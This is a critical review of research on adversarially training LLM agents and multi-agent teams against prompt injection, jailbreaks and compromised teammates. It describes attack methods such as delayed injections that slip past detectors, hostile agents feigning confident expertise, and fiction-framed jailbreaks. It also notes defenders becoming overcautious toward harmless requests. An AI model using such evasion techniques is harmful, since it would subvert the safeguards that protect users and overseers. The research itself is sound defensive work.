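The table gives results for the 3B teams before and after training. The *AutoInject* and *UserHijack* figures are averages over three sets of tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science questions and programming.

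| Layout | Attack | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, trained | Contagion, untrained | Contagion, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | NetSafe | 11.9% | 6.9% | 36.1% | 35.6% |
| Chain | AutoInject | 16.9% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 1.9% |
| Chain | UserHijack | 28.0% | 7.9% | 35.2% | 10.9% |
| Tree | NetSafe | 27.7% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 35.0% |
| Tree | AutoInject | 14.5% | 0.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
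| Tree | UserHijack | 32.9% | 7.2% | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Complete | NetSafe | 42.6% | 0.3% | 54.7% | 3.7% |
| Complete | AutoInject | 26.5% | 5.1% | 50.3% | 29.9% |
| Complete | UserHijack | 31.2% | 12.7% | 58.5% | 38.6% |

Attack success fell in every row, usually by more than half, so some of the protection carried over to entry points that were probably new to the team. But in all three layouts, training helped less against *UserHijack* than against *AutoInject*, even though *AutoInject* is less like the training. An attack in the user's name may be harder to resist because an agent has to act on its user's instructions but can disregard a teammate's.

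The weakest result is for *NetSafe* in the chain, where attack success fell from 11.88% to 6.93% and contagion only from 36.14% to 35.64%. Most of the *NetSafe* success rates are multiples of 1/101, so the test probably had 101 cases, with successful attacks falling from 12 to 7. With so few cases, the margin of error on the drop in attack success is about ±8 percentage points, so chance could explain all of it.

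In a team of three, contagion would be 33.3% if the agent with the dark traits always misbehaved and its teammates never did, which may explain the observed rate of about 36%. The healthy agents in the chain may therefore have resisted the attack well, but they did so without the training too. In the complete layout, the same attack left contagion at only 3.7%. If Pan and colleagues include the manipulated agent in this rate, it must usually have ignored its own hostile profile there. They don't explain why it did so in one layout and not in another.

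In the complete layout, the results for the other two attacks show that a team can give a safe final answer even when some of its agents behave unsafely. Under *AutoInject*, only about 5% of the trained 3B team's answers were harmful, but 30% of its agents had behaved unsafely along the way. This may not matter if the agents only talk, but an agent that can send emails or run code may do harm before a teammate corrects it.

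The 7B teams improved more under *NetSafe* in the chain layout, where training reduced attack success from 21.8% to 1.0% and contagion from 40.4% to 19.1%. In the complete layout, contagion still reached 45% after training under *AutoInject* on the maths questions.

The three layouts also don't test transfer between layouts. Pan and colleagues don't say which layout the teams trained in, or whether a separate team trained in each, so each team may have been tested only in layouts it had trained in.

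### Where the table and the text disagree

Pan and colleagues' abstract says that attack success rates stayed below 20% for the trained teams and reached up to 38.33% for the alternatives. The results table supports the figure for the trained teams, whose worst result was 17.68%. The figure for the alternatives is too low, since the untrained 3B team reached 42.57%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 65.53% as an attack success rate, but the table lists it as a contagion rate. Pan and colleagues also write that their models strive to keep contagion below 35% in all settings, but the table has values up to 50.42%.

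These slips don't all favour the method, and they can't explain such a large and consistent reduction in attack success. The contagion claim matters more because it makes the individual agents look safer than they were.

Pan and colleagues also compared their training with an "inspector", an extra agent that monitors all messages and corrects malicious ones. The trained 3B teams had lower attack success than an untrained 3B team with an inspector in 18 of 21 comparisons. But under *NetSafe* in the chain, the inspector did much better, with 2.0% attack success and 2.2% contagion. Using an inspector doesn't require retraining the agents, but it adds running costs, and the team loses its protection if an attacker compromises the inspector.

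A stronger starting model could matter more than adversarial training. In the complete layout under *UserHijack*, a team built from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, had an attack success rate of at most 1.1% without adversarial training. The trained 7B team's rate was between 6.7% and 14.9%. It is therefore hard to tell from results on small Qwen models how much the training would add to a model that already refuses well.

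### Evolving attackers against a fixed list

To test whether the attackers' learning mattered, Pan and colleagues trained another team against a fixed pool of jailbreaks. The team that faced evolving attackers resisted *NetSafe* better, with about 12% lower attack success, but had only a marginal advantage under *AutoInject* and *UserHijack*. It also performed up to 4% better on ordinary tasks.

The benefit was largest for the attack that least resembled the training. This is encouraging if the result holds up, because a team that had only memorised the pool would probably do worst against that attack. But this is one comparison, and Pan and colleagues don't give the number of training runs or a margin of error. They also measured how far the attackers' prompts had moved from the original pool. After some fluctuation, the prompts became more varied later in training, and the defenders grew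 more robust over the same period. The researchers suggest that the variety caused the robustness, but both would also increase simply because training continued.

In a similar comparison between agents trained as a team and agents trained individually, joint training again lowered attack success under *NetSafe* by about 12%. The paper attributes this to agents learning to defend one another.

The method grew out of the same group's earlier work, *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Evo-MARL* trained only the defenders with reinforcement learning. The attack prompts changed by random mutation and recombination, and the most successful survived into the next generation. All defenders shared one set of weights and trained in a chain of three, with the attack starting at a randomly chosen agent and continuing through every later one.

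This earlier study tested the agents in a different layout from the one used in training. In the new layout, an easily fooled agent that could read images answered first, and three others then decided in turn whether to agree. Training cut attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 69% to 48% with the smaller model and from 76% to 68% with the larger one. The training therefore helped outside its own layout, but without a team trained in the new layout for comparison, we can't tell how much of the possible benefit it delivered.

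### Learning whom to listen to

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) trains a network of about 250,000 to 270,000 parameters that redraws the connections between agents in every round of a discussion, and leaves the agents' own weights unchanged. The hostile agents argue for wrong answers rather than produce harmful content, so the paper measures how often the team answers correctly.

In the standard test, six initially honest agents discuss a multiple-choice or maths question over four rounds. Two to four of them turn hostile in round 3 or 4, without changing their role or announcing it. Each then defends a wrong answer in the tone of an expert, claims to be highly confident and asks the others to give its answer priority. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, an honest agent's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 37.3% after it read a single hostile message.

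Before each new round, the network looks at three things about every agent: its latest answer and reasoning, how similar these are to what it wrote in round 1, and how they compare with the agents it heard from. A recurrent network combines this with its memory of earlier rounds and gives agent $i$ a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The program drops agents whose scores are well below average. It then connects the rest so as to make

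$$\sum_{(i,j) \in G} c_i c_j$$

as large as possible, where $G$ is the set of connections from one agent to another. It does this by adding the connections with the highest products first and skipping any that would create a loop.

Suppose three agents score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The value of the connection between the first two is 0.72, and the values of their connections to the third are 0.18 and 0.16. If agents need at least the average score minus 0.1 to take part in a round, the cut-off is about 0.53 and the third agent is left out of that round. The scores also determine how much each agent's answer counts in the final vote after the last round.

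The reward depends only on whether the team's final answer is correct, so nobody has to label the hostile agents. The network learns to favour whatever behaviour goes with correct answers.

With two hostile agents out of six, teams using TodyComm averaged 79% correct over five benchmarks, compared with 77% for AgentPrune, which removes connections between agents during training and then keeps the remaining ones fixed. With four hostile agents, TodyComm averaged 73% and AgentPrune 56%. The advantage therefore depends largely on how many agents are hostile. With two hostile agents, TodyComm did worse than AgentPrune on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

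### From one kind of disruption to another

Fan and colleagues tested the network under conditions that differed from its training in one or more ways. In a targeted attack, each hostile agent argues for a specific wrong option. In an untargeted attack, each hostile agent's model picks an option from a list without the correct one. The agents turned hostile at either a random or a fixed round.

The table gives the team's accuracy when four of its six agents are hostile, on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the "matched" columns, the network was trained under the same conditions as in the test. The first two rows use Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the others use GPT-4.1-nano.

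| Training → test | MMLU, matched | MMLU, changed | ARC, matched | ARC, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted → untargeted | 59.5% | 55.6% | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| Untargeted → targeted | 60.1% | 49.7% | 79.3% | 76.9% |
| Four agents → six agents | 64.7% | 64.1% | 81.1% | 84.6% |
| Other benchmark → this one | 64.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| Other benchmark, fixed round → this one, random round | 64.7% | 60.1% | 81.1% | 81.9% |

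Most of the changes made little difference. The MMLU test had only 153 questions, so its scores have a margin of error of about ±8 points. The margin for the 299 ARC questions is about ±5. Only the fall from 60.1% to 49.7% stands out. Even after that fall, the team scored about twice as high as AgentPrune, which scored 24% against the targeted attack.

The outbreak test always changed the benchmark as well. The last two rows give a rough estimate of the loss from timing alone, about 2 points on MMLU.

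Defending was sometimes harder when several conditions changed at once. Fan and colleagues trained one network on ARC questions with 40% of the agents hostile and untargeted attacks that always started in the same round. They then tested it on MMLU with 70% hostile agents and targeted attacks that started at random times. Its accuracy was 45.1%, roughly 15 points below the matched result for four hostile agents. Another network scored 66.0% after the same increase in hostile agents and a change in both benchmark and attack type, but it had trained with random timing and was tested with fixed timing.

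The difference suggests that training with random timing prepares networks for fixed timing better than the reverse. Similarly, networks trained with 70% hostile agents did well against 40%. The reward-poisoning experiments showed the same kind of asymmetry.

In all these tests, the hostile agents turned hostile late and then argued for a wrong answer, and the network relies heavily on detecting that change. When Fan and colleagues removed the comparison with round 1, accuracy on MMLU with four hostile agents fell from 64.7% to 53.3%. An agent that is hostile from the start could defend the same wrong answer throughout and look consistent. Fan and colleagues don't report testing such agents, or hostile agents with access to the network's scoring method.

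They do prove a bound on how much a team can lose because the network's scores are inaccurate. If $F(G)$ is the expected accuracy with connections $G$, $G^*$ is the best possible set and $\hat G$ is the one that the network picks, then with high probability

$$F(G^*) - F(\hat G) \le \Pi + 2(2a + a^2 + \nu)B + 2b.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the loss from dropping useful agents, $a$ is the largest error in any score, and $B$ is the largest number of connections allowed. $\nu$ and $b$ measure how far the real system departs from the simplified model in which connections contribute independently. The bound takes $a$ as given, but an unseen attack does its damage by making the scores wrong, so the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against it. The bound is also very loose. Six agents can have up to 15 connections without a loop. With that many, a score error of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 3.1 even if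 every other error is zero, although accuracy can't fall by more than 1.

### The first agent or the last

Which agent is compromised makes a large difference, though an attacker may not be able to choose. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in teams of four agents built from Qwen3-8B. They replaced the model at one position with a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed, kept the role's instructions the same, and sent the team 159 harmful requests from HarmBench.

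One team was a chain in which a solver drafted an answer, a verifier looked for errors, a corrector fixed them and a decider gave the final answer. In the other, three analysers worked independently and a synthesiser combined their results. These are the attack success rates before any training.

| Compromised position in the chain | Attack success | Compromised position in the hierarchy | Attack success |
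| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.6% | None | 19.5% |
| Solver | 42.8% | Analyser 1 | 27.0% |
| Verifier | 19.5% | Analyser 2 | 22.6% |
| Corrector | 20.8% | Analyser 3 | 25.8% |
| Decider | 18.9% | Synthesiser | 52.8% |
| All four | 54.7% | All four | 73.0% |

Damage was greatest at the first position in the chain and the last in the hierarchy, probably because the agents there write most of the answer. The chain's verifier is told to check for mistakes in method, algebra and units, which would not stop it from approving a technically correct answer to a harmful request. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the other positions may be noise.

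Since a defender usually doesn't know which agent an attacker will compromise, Chen and colleagues trained all four roles. Their main interest was in doing this without a central computer that collects everyone's data. Each role keeps its own copy of a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, and the procedure repeats three steps:

1. Each role trains its copy on its own messages, with a penalty for moving too far from the shared version.
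2. The roles average their copies to form a new shared version.
3. Each role adds the remaining gap between its copy and the shared version to a running total, which corrects its next round of training.

This is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for splitting one optimisation problem among several computers. The training data consisted of 380 harmful requests, which the team should refuse, and 300 ordinary exam questions, which it should answer.

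Training cut attack success on HarmBench from 42.8% to 25.2% when the solver was compromised, and from 52.8% to 26.4% when the synthesiser was. Training on a central computer did about as well. The protection also extended to three other collections of harmful requests. However, training made the teams somewhat too cautious. The team with the compromised synthesiser refused 13.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 8.4%. Accuracy on maths problems hardly changed.

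The solver and the synthesiser were each compromised in both training and testing, so these results don't show that training all roles protects every position. Chen and colleagues varied the compromised position only in untrained teams. A direct test would train a team with the solver compromised, then compromise the verifier or the decider instead, and compare the result with that of a team trained with that position compromised.

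There is some reason to expect the protection to transfer, because all roles end up with the same adapter, so what one role learns about refusing reaches the others. But sharing the adapter was not enough by itself. In the chain, attack success fell only to 41.5% when the roles were trained separately and to 42.1% when their weights were averaged without the running correction.

Unlike most of the researchers discussed so far, Chen and colleagues trained the compromised agent along with the healthy ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from teaching the compromised model to refuse again. An attacker who installed a new unsafe model after training would undo that part, and no result shows how much of the gain it accounts for and how much comes from what the other agents learned.

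The benefit did not carry over to a shorter chain either. A team of three with a compromised solver started from a similar attack success rate, 40.3%, but the same distributed training lowered it by only 3.1 points, or 5 of the 159 requests. Centralised training lowered it by 5.0 points. Chen and colleagues don't explain why removing one agent made such a difference, even though this team was trained and tested at the same size.

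## Does an attacker that learns during training prevent overfitting?

A defender that trains against a fixed list of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks without learning what they have in common. An attacker that keeps learning should make this harder, because it has to look for a new attack when the old one no longer brings it reward. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, however, the evolving attackers gave the teams a clear advantage against only one of three test attacks.

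Most research on training language models against a learning attacker uses a single agent as the defender, so it is only indirect evidence about teams. An agent that reads a hostile web page is in much the same position as one that reads a message from a compromised teammate, but these experiments can't show whether an unsafe instruction would spread from one agent to the next.

### Training against earlier attackers

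*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, a method that trains an attacker together with an agent that uses web pages. The agent has a task, such as booking a flight, and some invented personal data, such as a password. At each step the attacker reads the page and writes a prompt injection, which the program inserts at a random place. The agent then clicks a button, fills in a field or takes some other action. The episode ends when the agent leaks any of the data, completes the task or fails, and the two models receive a reward only at that point.

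| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data leaked | +1 | −1 |
| Task completed | −1 | +1 |
| Task failed or out of time | −1 | −1 |

The paper calls this a zero-sum game, but the last row doesn't add up to zero. The attacker gains nothing by merely obstructing the agent, so it concentrates on leaks. The agent can't earn a reward by stalling. But its reward is no lower for a leak than for a failed task, so training doesn't encourage it to abandon a task when continuing is risky.

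Neither model could do much at first, so Wang and colleagues trained both to imitate the successful episodes from 10,000 played by larger models, and then started reinforcement learning. After each round, the program saves a checkpoint of the attacker. In the next rounds, the agent faces an attacker drawn at random from all the checkpoints so far, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent. The random draw is meant to prevent the cycle seen in rock-paper-scissors, but it gives the agent less practice against new attacks. By the fifteenth round, the agent faces the newest attacker in only about one episode in fifteen.

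The first tests used new tasks from BrowserGym, the collection of simulated web tasks in which the agent had trained. Agents from later stages of training leaked less against every attacker. The attackers also improved with training, causing more leaks in every agent. When both came from the same stage, attack success rose over time, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent. Wang and colleagues also tested the final agents from several methods against the final attackers from those methods. The ARLAS agent leaked least against every attacker, including those it had not trained against. An agent trained only against the latest attacker did worse, and was about as safe as one trained against an attacker that revised its prompts but never changed its weights.

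They then tested the agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for jobs such as banking and office work, and some tools return text containing injections. Both the environment and the attacks were new. Training lowered attack success from 6.3% to 5.4% for an agent based on Gemma 3 12B, and from 1.6% to 1.4% for one based on Qwen3 14B. The untrained models rarely fell for these attacks, which left little room for improvement, but the relative reductions were also small, at about one seventh and one eighth.

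Without the earlier checkpoints, the Gemma agent's rate was 6.6%, slightly worse than with no training. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population of attackers is critical. However, SPAG, an older method they adapted for comparison, also used only the latest attacker, and it reached 5.4% too. Their BrowserGym results are better evidence for keeping earlier attackers than their AgentDojo results are.

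### CoDeL's search for delayed attacks

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) began by demonstrating overfitting. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful request looked like an ordinary part of the job and the harmful action came several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the injection point and the misused tool the same. The rewritten attacks raised the success rate from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a separate detector that monitors the agent.

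Their own method, CoDeL, looks for such delayed attacks during training. The attacker, which they call the prober, is a language model whose weights don't change. What it learns goes into a search tree for each task, with branches for the moment of the injection, the method and the exact wording. Twenty hand-written patterns give the search a start. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prober follows promising branches of the tree and writes 15 attacks per task.
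2. The current defender faces each attack. Another model judges whether the attack succeeded and when the defender first departed from its task.
3. The program records the outcomes in the tree, so that the search spends less time on attacks that no longer work.
4. The defender trains on the new attacks. By default, a quarter of its training prompts come from clean episodes.

The delay between the moment when the injection becomes readable and the defender's first departure from the task is the attack's latency. Yang and colleagues divide it by the length of the episode to get $\tilde\Lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. At each fork in the tree, the search takes the branch $v$ with the highest value of

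$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}},$$

where $N_v$ counts the attacks tried on that branch, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ counts the successful ones, $N_u$ counts all the attacks tried at the fork, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours attacks that succeed often and late. A branch where 8 of 10 attacks worked with an average latency of 0.2 gets 0.16, while one where only 4 of 10 worked with a latency of 0.6 gets 0.24. The second term favours branches with few attempts, which keeps the search from settling on one trick too soon.

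The defender is rewarded separately for safety and for progress. It earns 2 points for recognising and refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying one. It also earns 1.2 for a step that advances the user's task and loses 2.5 for a wasted step. Yang and colleagues calculated that, with these values, the defender does better to decline an action once the chance that the action serves an attack exceeds 27%. If the penalty for obeying an injection were 12 instead of 8, the threshold would fall to 21%, and they expected the defender to start refusing everything.

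On AgentDojo tasks kept out of training, CoDeL cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 63% to 78%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the prober, the attacker that learns during training, with AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks, the defender soon withstood every attack in training, but 9.7% of the test attacks succeeded. That gap between training and test results looks like overfitting, and the learning attacker more than halved it.

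### How new were CoDeL's test attacks?

Yang and colleagues then tested the finished defender, without further training, on AutoDojo and ASPI, two test suites developed by other researchers. Yang and colleagues say both suites adapt their injections to the defence under test. The table gives attack success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. PIGuard is another separate detector, and its AutoDojo figure is calculated from a percentage difference in the text.

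| Defence | AgentDojo | AutoDojo | ASPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 17.0% | about 42% | 29.9% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | – | 19.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 8.1% | 12.4% |

CoDeL has the lowest rate in every column. The comparison with Meta-SecAlign is reasonably fair, because Yang and colleagues retrained that model on the same data. They conclude that CoDeL remains effective against adaptive attacks that weaken the other defences. The ASPI results support this only in part. CoDeL's rate there was three times its AgentDojo rate, while Meta-SecAlign's was 2.6 times as high. CoDeL's rate rose by fewer percentage points on both suites, but it started lower.

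AutoDojo and ASPI also build on AgentDojo, where this defender had already trained with the same tools, kinds of task and data format. Some of the user tasks may have been in its training, since the paper doesn't report whether the two suites kept the same split between training and test tasks. The suites therefore test new and adapted injections in a familiar setting.

The third test used 132 delayed attacks, which Yang and colleagues call LatentDojo. CoDeL again had the lowest attack success rate at both short and long delays, while PIGuard's rate rose from 26% to 42% as the delay grew. But CoDeL's own prober had found these attacks in a separate run against a defender that did not learn, where it raised its success rate from 27% to 66%. The test of ROMANCE in StarCraft II had a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues don't report running the same search against the finished CoDeL defender,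 which would have been a strong adaptive test.

It also doesn't report how the defender trained on fixed attacks performed on any of the three sets. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the protection came from the learning attacker and how much from the reward or the clean episodes. We can't calculate a transfer ratio either, because the results on AutoDojo and ASPI leave out the undefended model.

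CoDeL did well on two unrelated benchmarks, with attack success rates of 1.0% on InjecAgent and 4.3% on part of Agent Security Bench. However, Yang and colleagues apparently trained a separate defender for each, so these results don't measure transfer between benchmarks. They could easily have tested transfer by running the AgentDojo defender on InjecAgent. ARLAS was trained on web pages and also tested on AgentDojo, where its gains were small.

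### Does it matter that the attacker learns?

*AgentSafeEvo* covers more kinds of attack. Its attacker writes whole tasks, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return. The attacks fall into six categories: direct and indirect prompt injection, malicious tool descriptions, misinformation, harmful use of tools, and jailbreaks in the user's request. The defender gains or loses one point for safety and another for doing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward over several attempts.

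This reward has a drawback. An attack that succeeds every time earns the attacker the most, but if every attempt gets the same reward, the defender has no better attempt to learn from. *AgentSafeEvo* therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary:

$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i - \bar\sigma}{\max_j |\sigma_j - \bar\sigma|},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task $i$, $\bar\sigma$ is the average over tasks written from the same starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The weight applies to both the attacker's and the defender's updates.

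*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game to train chat models against jailbreaks. The attacker first learned 20 ways of disguising a harmful request, and then the two sides took turns training. Like CoDeL and *AgentSafeEvo*, *MAGIC* includes a version in which the attacker does not learn. The table compares attack success rates.

| Method | Test | Undefended | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
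| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoDeL | AgentDojo | 36.4% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| *AgentSafeEvo* | AgentDojo | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| *AgentSafeEvo* | Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| *AgentSafeEvo* | MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| *MAGIC* | WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |

CoDeL's fixed attacker is a list of attacks that never changes, while the fixed attackers in *AgentSafeEvo* and *MAGIC* keep writing new attacks with frozen weights. This may explain why, on AgentDojo, the learning attacker made a clear difference for CoDeL and almost none for *AgentSafeEvo*. New attacks may prevent much of the overfitting on that benchmark even if the attacker doesn't learn, though the two studies also used different models and training data.

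Learning helped more on the other two *AgentSafeEvo* benchmarks, but part of the advantage came from the weighting, which the fixed-attacker version lacked. With a learning attacker and no weighting, attack success was 22.9% on Agent-SafetyBench and 32.9% on MCP Security Bench, so learning accounts for more than half of the advantage.

Other researchers made these benchmarks, but the training covered the main kinds of attack they contain. Leaving one of the six categories out of training and then testing on it would have shown whether protection carries over to new kinds of attack. The benchmark attacks also don't adapt to the defender. In a test on 100 new starting points, the final attacker succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender and 92.6% against the original model. The defender had clearly improved, but its remaining weakness to an attacker trained alongside it makes the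 6.2% on AgentDojo look much less reassuring.

*MAGIC* tested its defenders on WildJailbreak, which had also supplied the requests for training. The defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted WildJailbreak better than the one trained against a learning attacker, but it answered only 81% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the other defender. The learning attacker therefore seems to have improved the balance between safety and usefulness rather than the resistance to attacks.

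In a harder test, Wen and colleagues used five automated methods to search for jailbreaks against the finished model. Success rates ranged from 11% to 55%, compared with 44% to 75% for the undefended model. The most effective method, AutoDAN-Turbo, still broke the defended model on more than half of the requests.

They prove a much stronger result, that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would never write. The proof is short because this type of equilibrium requires the best response to each prompt separately, and refusing is always a safe option. But training corrects the defender only on prompts the attacker writes, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training will reach this equilibrium.

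### How a successful attacker becomes repetitive

A learning attacker shows the defender little that is new if it keeps writing the same attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that training both sides with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) tends to sharply reduce the variety of attacks, and warns that this may limit the defender's robustness to new ones. GRPO, which ARLAS, *AgentSafeEvo* and *MAGIC* also use, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than average.

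Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the loss of diversity, using jailbreaks against a chat model. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request, and each attack gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose that two attacks succeed and both present the request as fiction. Each gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the other 14 get about −0.4. The attacker will use fiction more often next time, which produces more successes with fiction and more reinforcement. An approach that failed this time but might have worked with slightly different wording becomes rarer. If all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero. Nothing in the reward favours trying something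 else, so only a change in the defender can force the attacker to move on.

To measure diversity, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers with a model that gives similar texts similar lists. For each request $b$, the spread $d_b$ is the average distance between pairs of attacks, normally eight of them. Attack diversity retention compares the attacker after $u$ updates with the untrained one:

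$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks for each request are as varied as they were before training. Tava counted a drop clearly below 0.75 as a loss of diversity, as long as the attacker remained effective.

After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs had diversity values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt broke the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two runs, diversity rose before it fell, reaching 1.66 in one of them, and none of the runs met the criterion after four or eight rounds. A shorter experiment might therefore have suggested that training makes attacks more varied.

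Attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical question grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. In one run, this approach made up 79% of the final successes, but in another, four approaches each made up between 17% and 32%. Overall diversity fell about equally in both runs, so an attacker can become more repetitive without relying on a single approach.

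Some of the fall in diversity may have occurred because the attacks grew longer, in two runs to about twice their original length, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the values were about 0.7, still below 1 but no longer clearly below 0.75. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen below the threshold, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

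### Stable updates and the untested defender

An attacker can also become repetitive because of a fault in its training. Tava tried to rule this out with four changes to the update. The first stopped an attack's length from affecting how much each word counts. The second skipped updates with too few useful examples and capped the number of examples in the rest. The third raised the learning rate gradually at the start of each update, and the fourth set a limit that reduced the incentive for large changes in any word's probability.

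With these changes, all 72 attacker updates across the three runs finished normally, and at most 2.9% of the attacks in any test were invalid. Diversity still fell, so an attacker can lose diversity even when it is functioning. But Tava ran no version without the four changes, so the experiment can't show whether they slowed the loss or had no effect. Tava also didn't run a version with a frozen defender, which could have shown whether training the two sides together contributed to the loss.

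The defender put little pressure on the attacker to change its attacks. The attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. A defender that learned faster might have made the attacks it faced most often fail and forced the attacker to find others, but Tava did not vary the defender's learning speed.

It is unknown whether the defender's robustness changed. Tava set aside 380 harmful requests for a final test but never used them, and the attack success rates above were measured either on the original defender or during training. The only result for the trained defender outside training is that, of 56 harmless prompts, it refused at most two more than before. The study confirms that attackers can become repetitive, but it does not show that this makes defenders more vulnerable to new attacks.

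The ARLAS and Tava findings on attack diversity can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that diversity increased throughout ARLAS training, but they measured it across all the checkpoints so far, while Tava measured each attacker separately. If one checkpoint wrote only one kind of attack and the next wrote only another, each would have no diversity on Tava's measure, but the two together would appear varied. This is also an argument for training the defender against earlier checkpoints, since the whole collection may stay varied even if each attacker does not.

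A trainer can also reward variety directly. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but not both. They generated a wide range of goals for the attacker, then rewarded it for attacks that differed from its past attempts.

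### OpenAI's automated attackers

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas web browser with a new adversarially trained model after its internal automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. In a post quoted by ITPro (2025), OpenAI said that it continuously trains its agents against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. This keeps adding new attacks to training, but the December update shows that earlier training had not covered the new class. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

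*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. GPT-Red is a language model that attacks other models, reads their responses and tries again. It learned by reinforcement learning at the same time as a varied group of defenders, according to a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). An attack that works on only one defender should earn less reward than an attack that works on many. OpenAI says the computing was on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs, and it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers report that robustness improved as they jointly increased the attacker's search during each attack, the computing for self-play, and the number of training environments.

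OpenAI's main result, from its own tests, is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, its leading model four months earlier, on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection. The ratio doesn't show how often the new model still fails, and the two models may differ in much more than this training. Training a second version of GPT-5.6 against a frozen attacker, then testing both versions against an outside attacker that adapts to each, would show how much the learning attacker contributed.

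Outside attackers matter because developers tend to test the kinds of attack they have trained on. *Learning to Attack and Defend* cites work by Nasr and colleagues as evidence that models trained on fixed collections of attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who change their strategy. An attacker that learns during training widens the range of attacks, but only within the settings where it operates. GPT-Red, for example, has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks involving images or other media, and jailbreaks.
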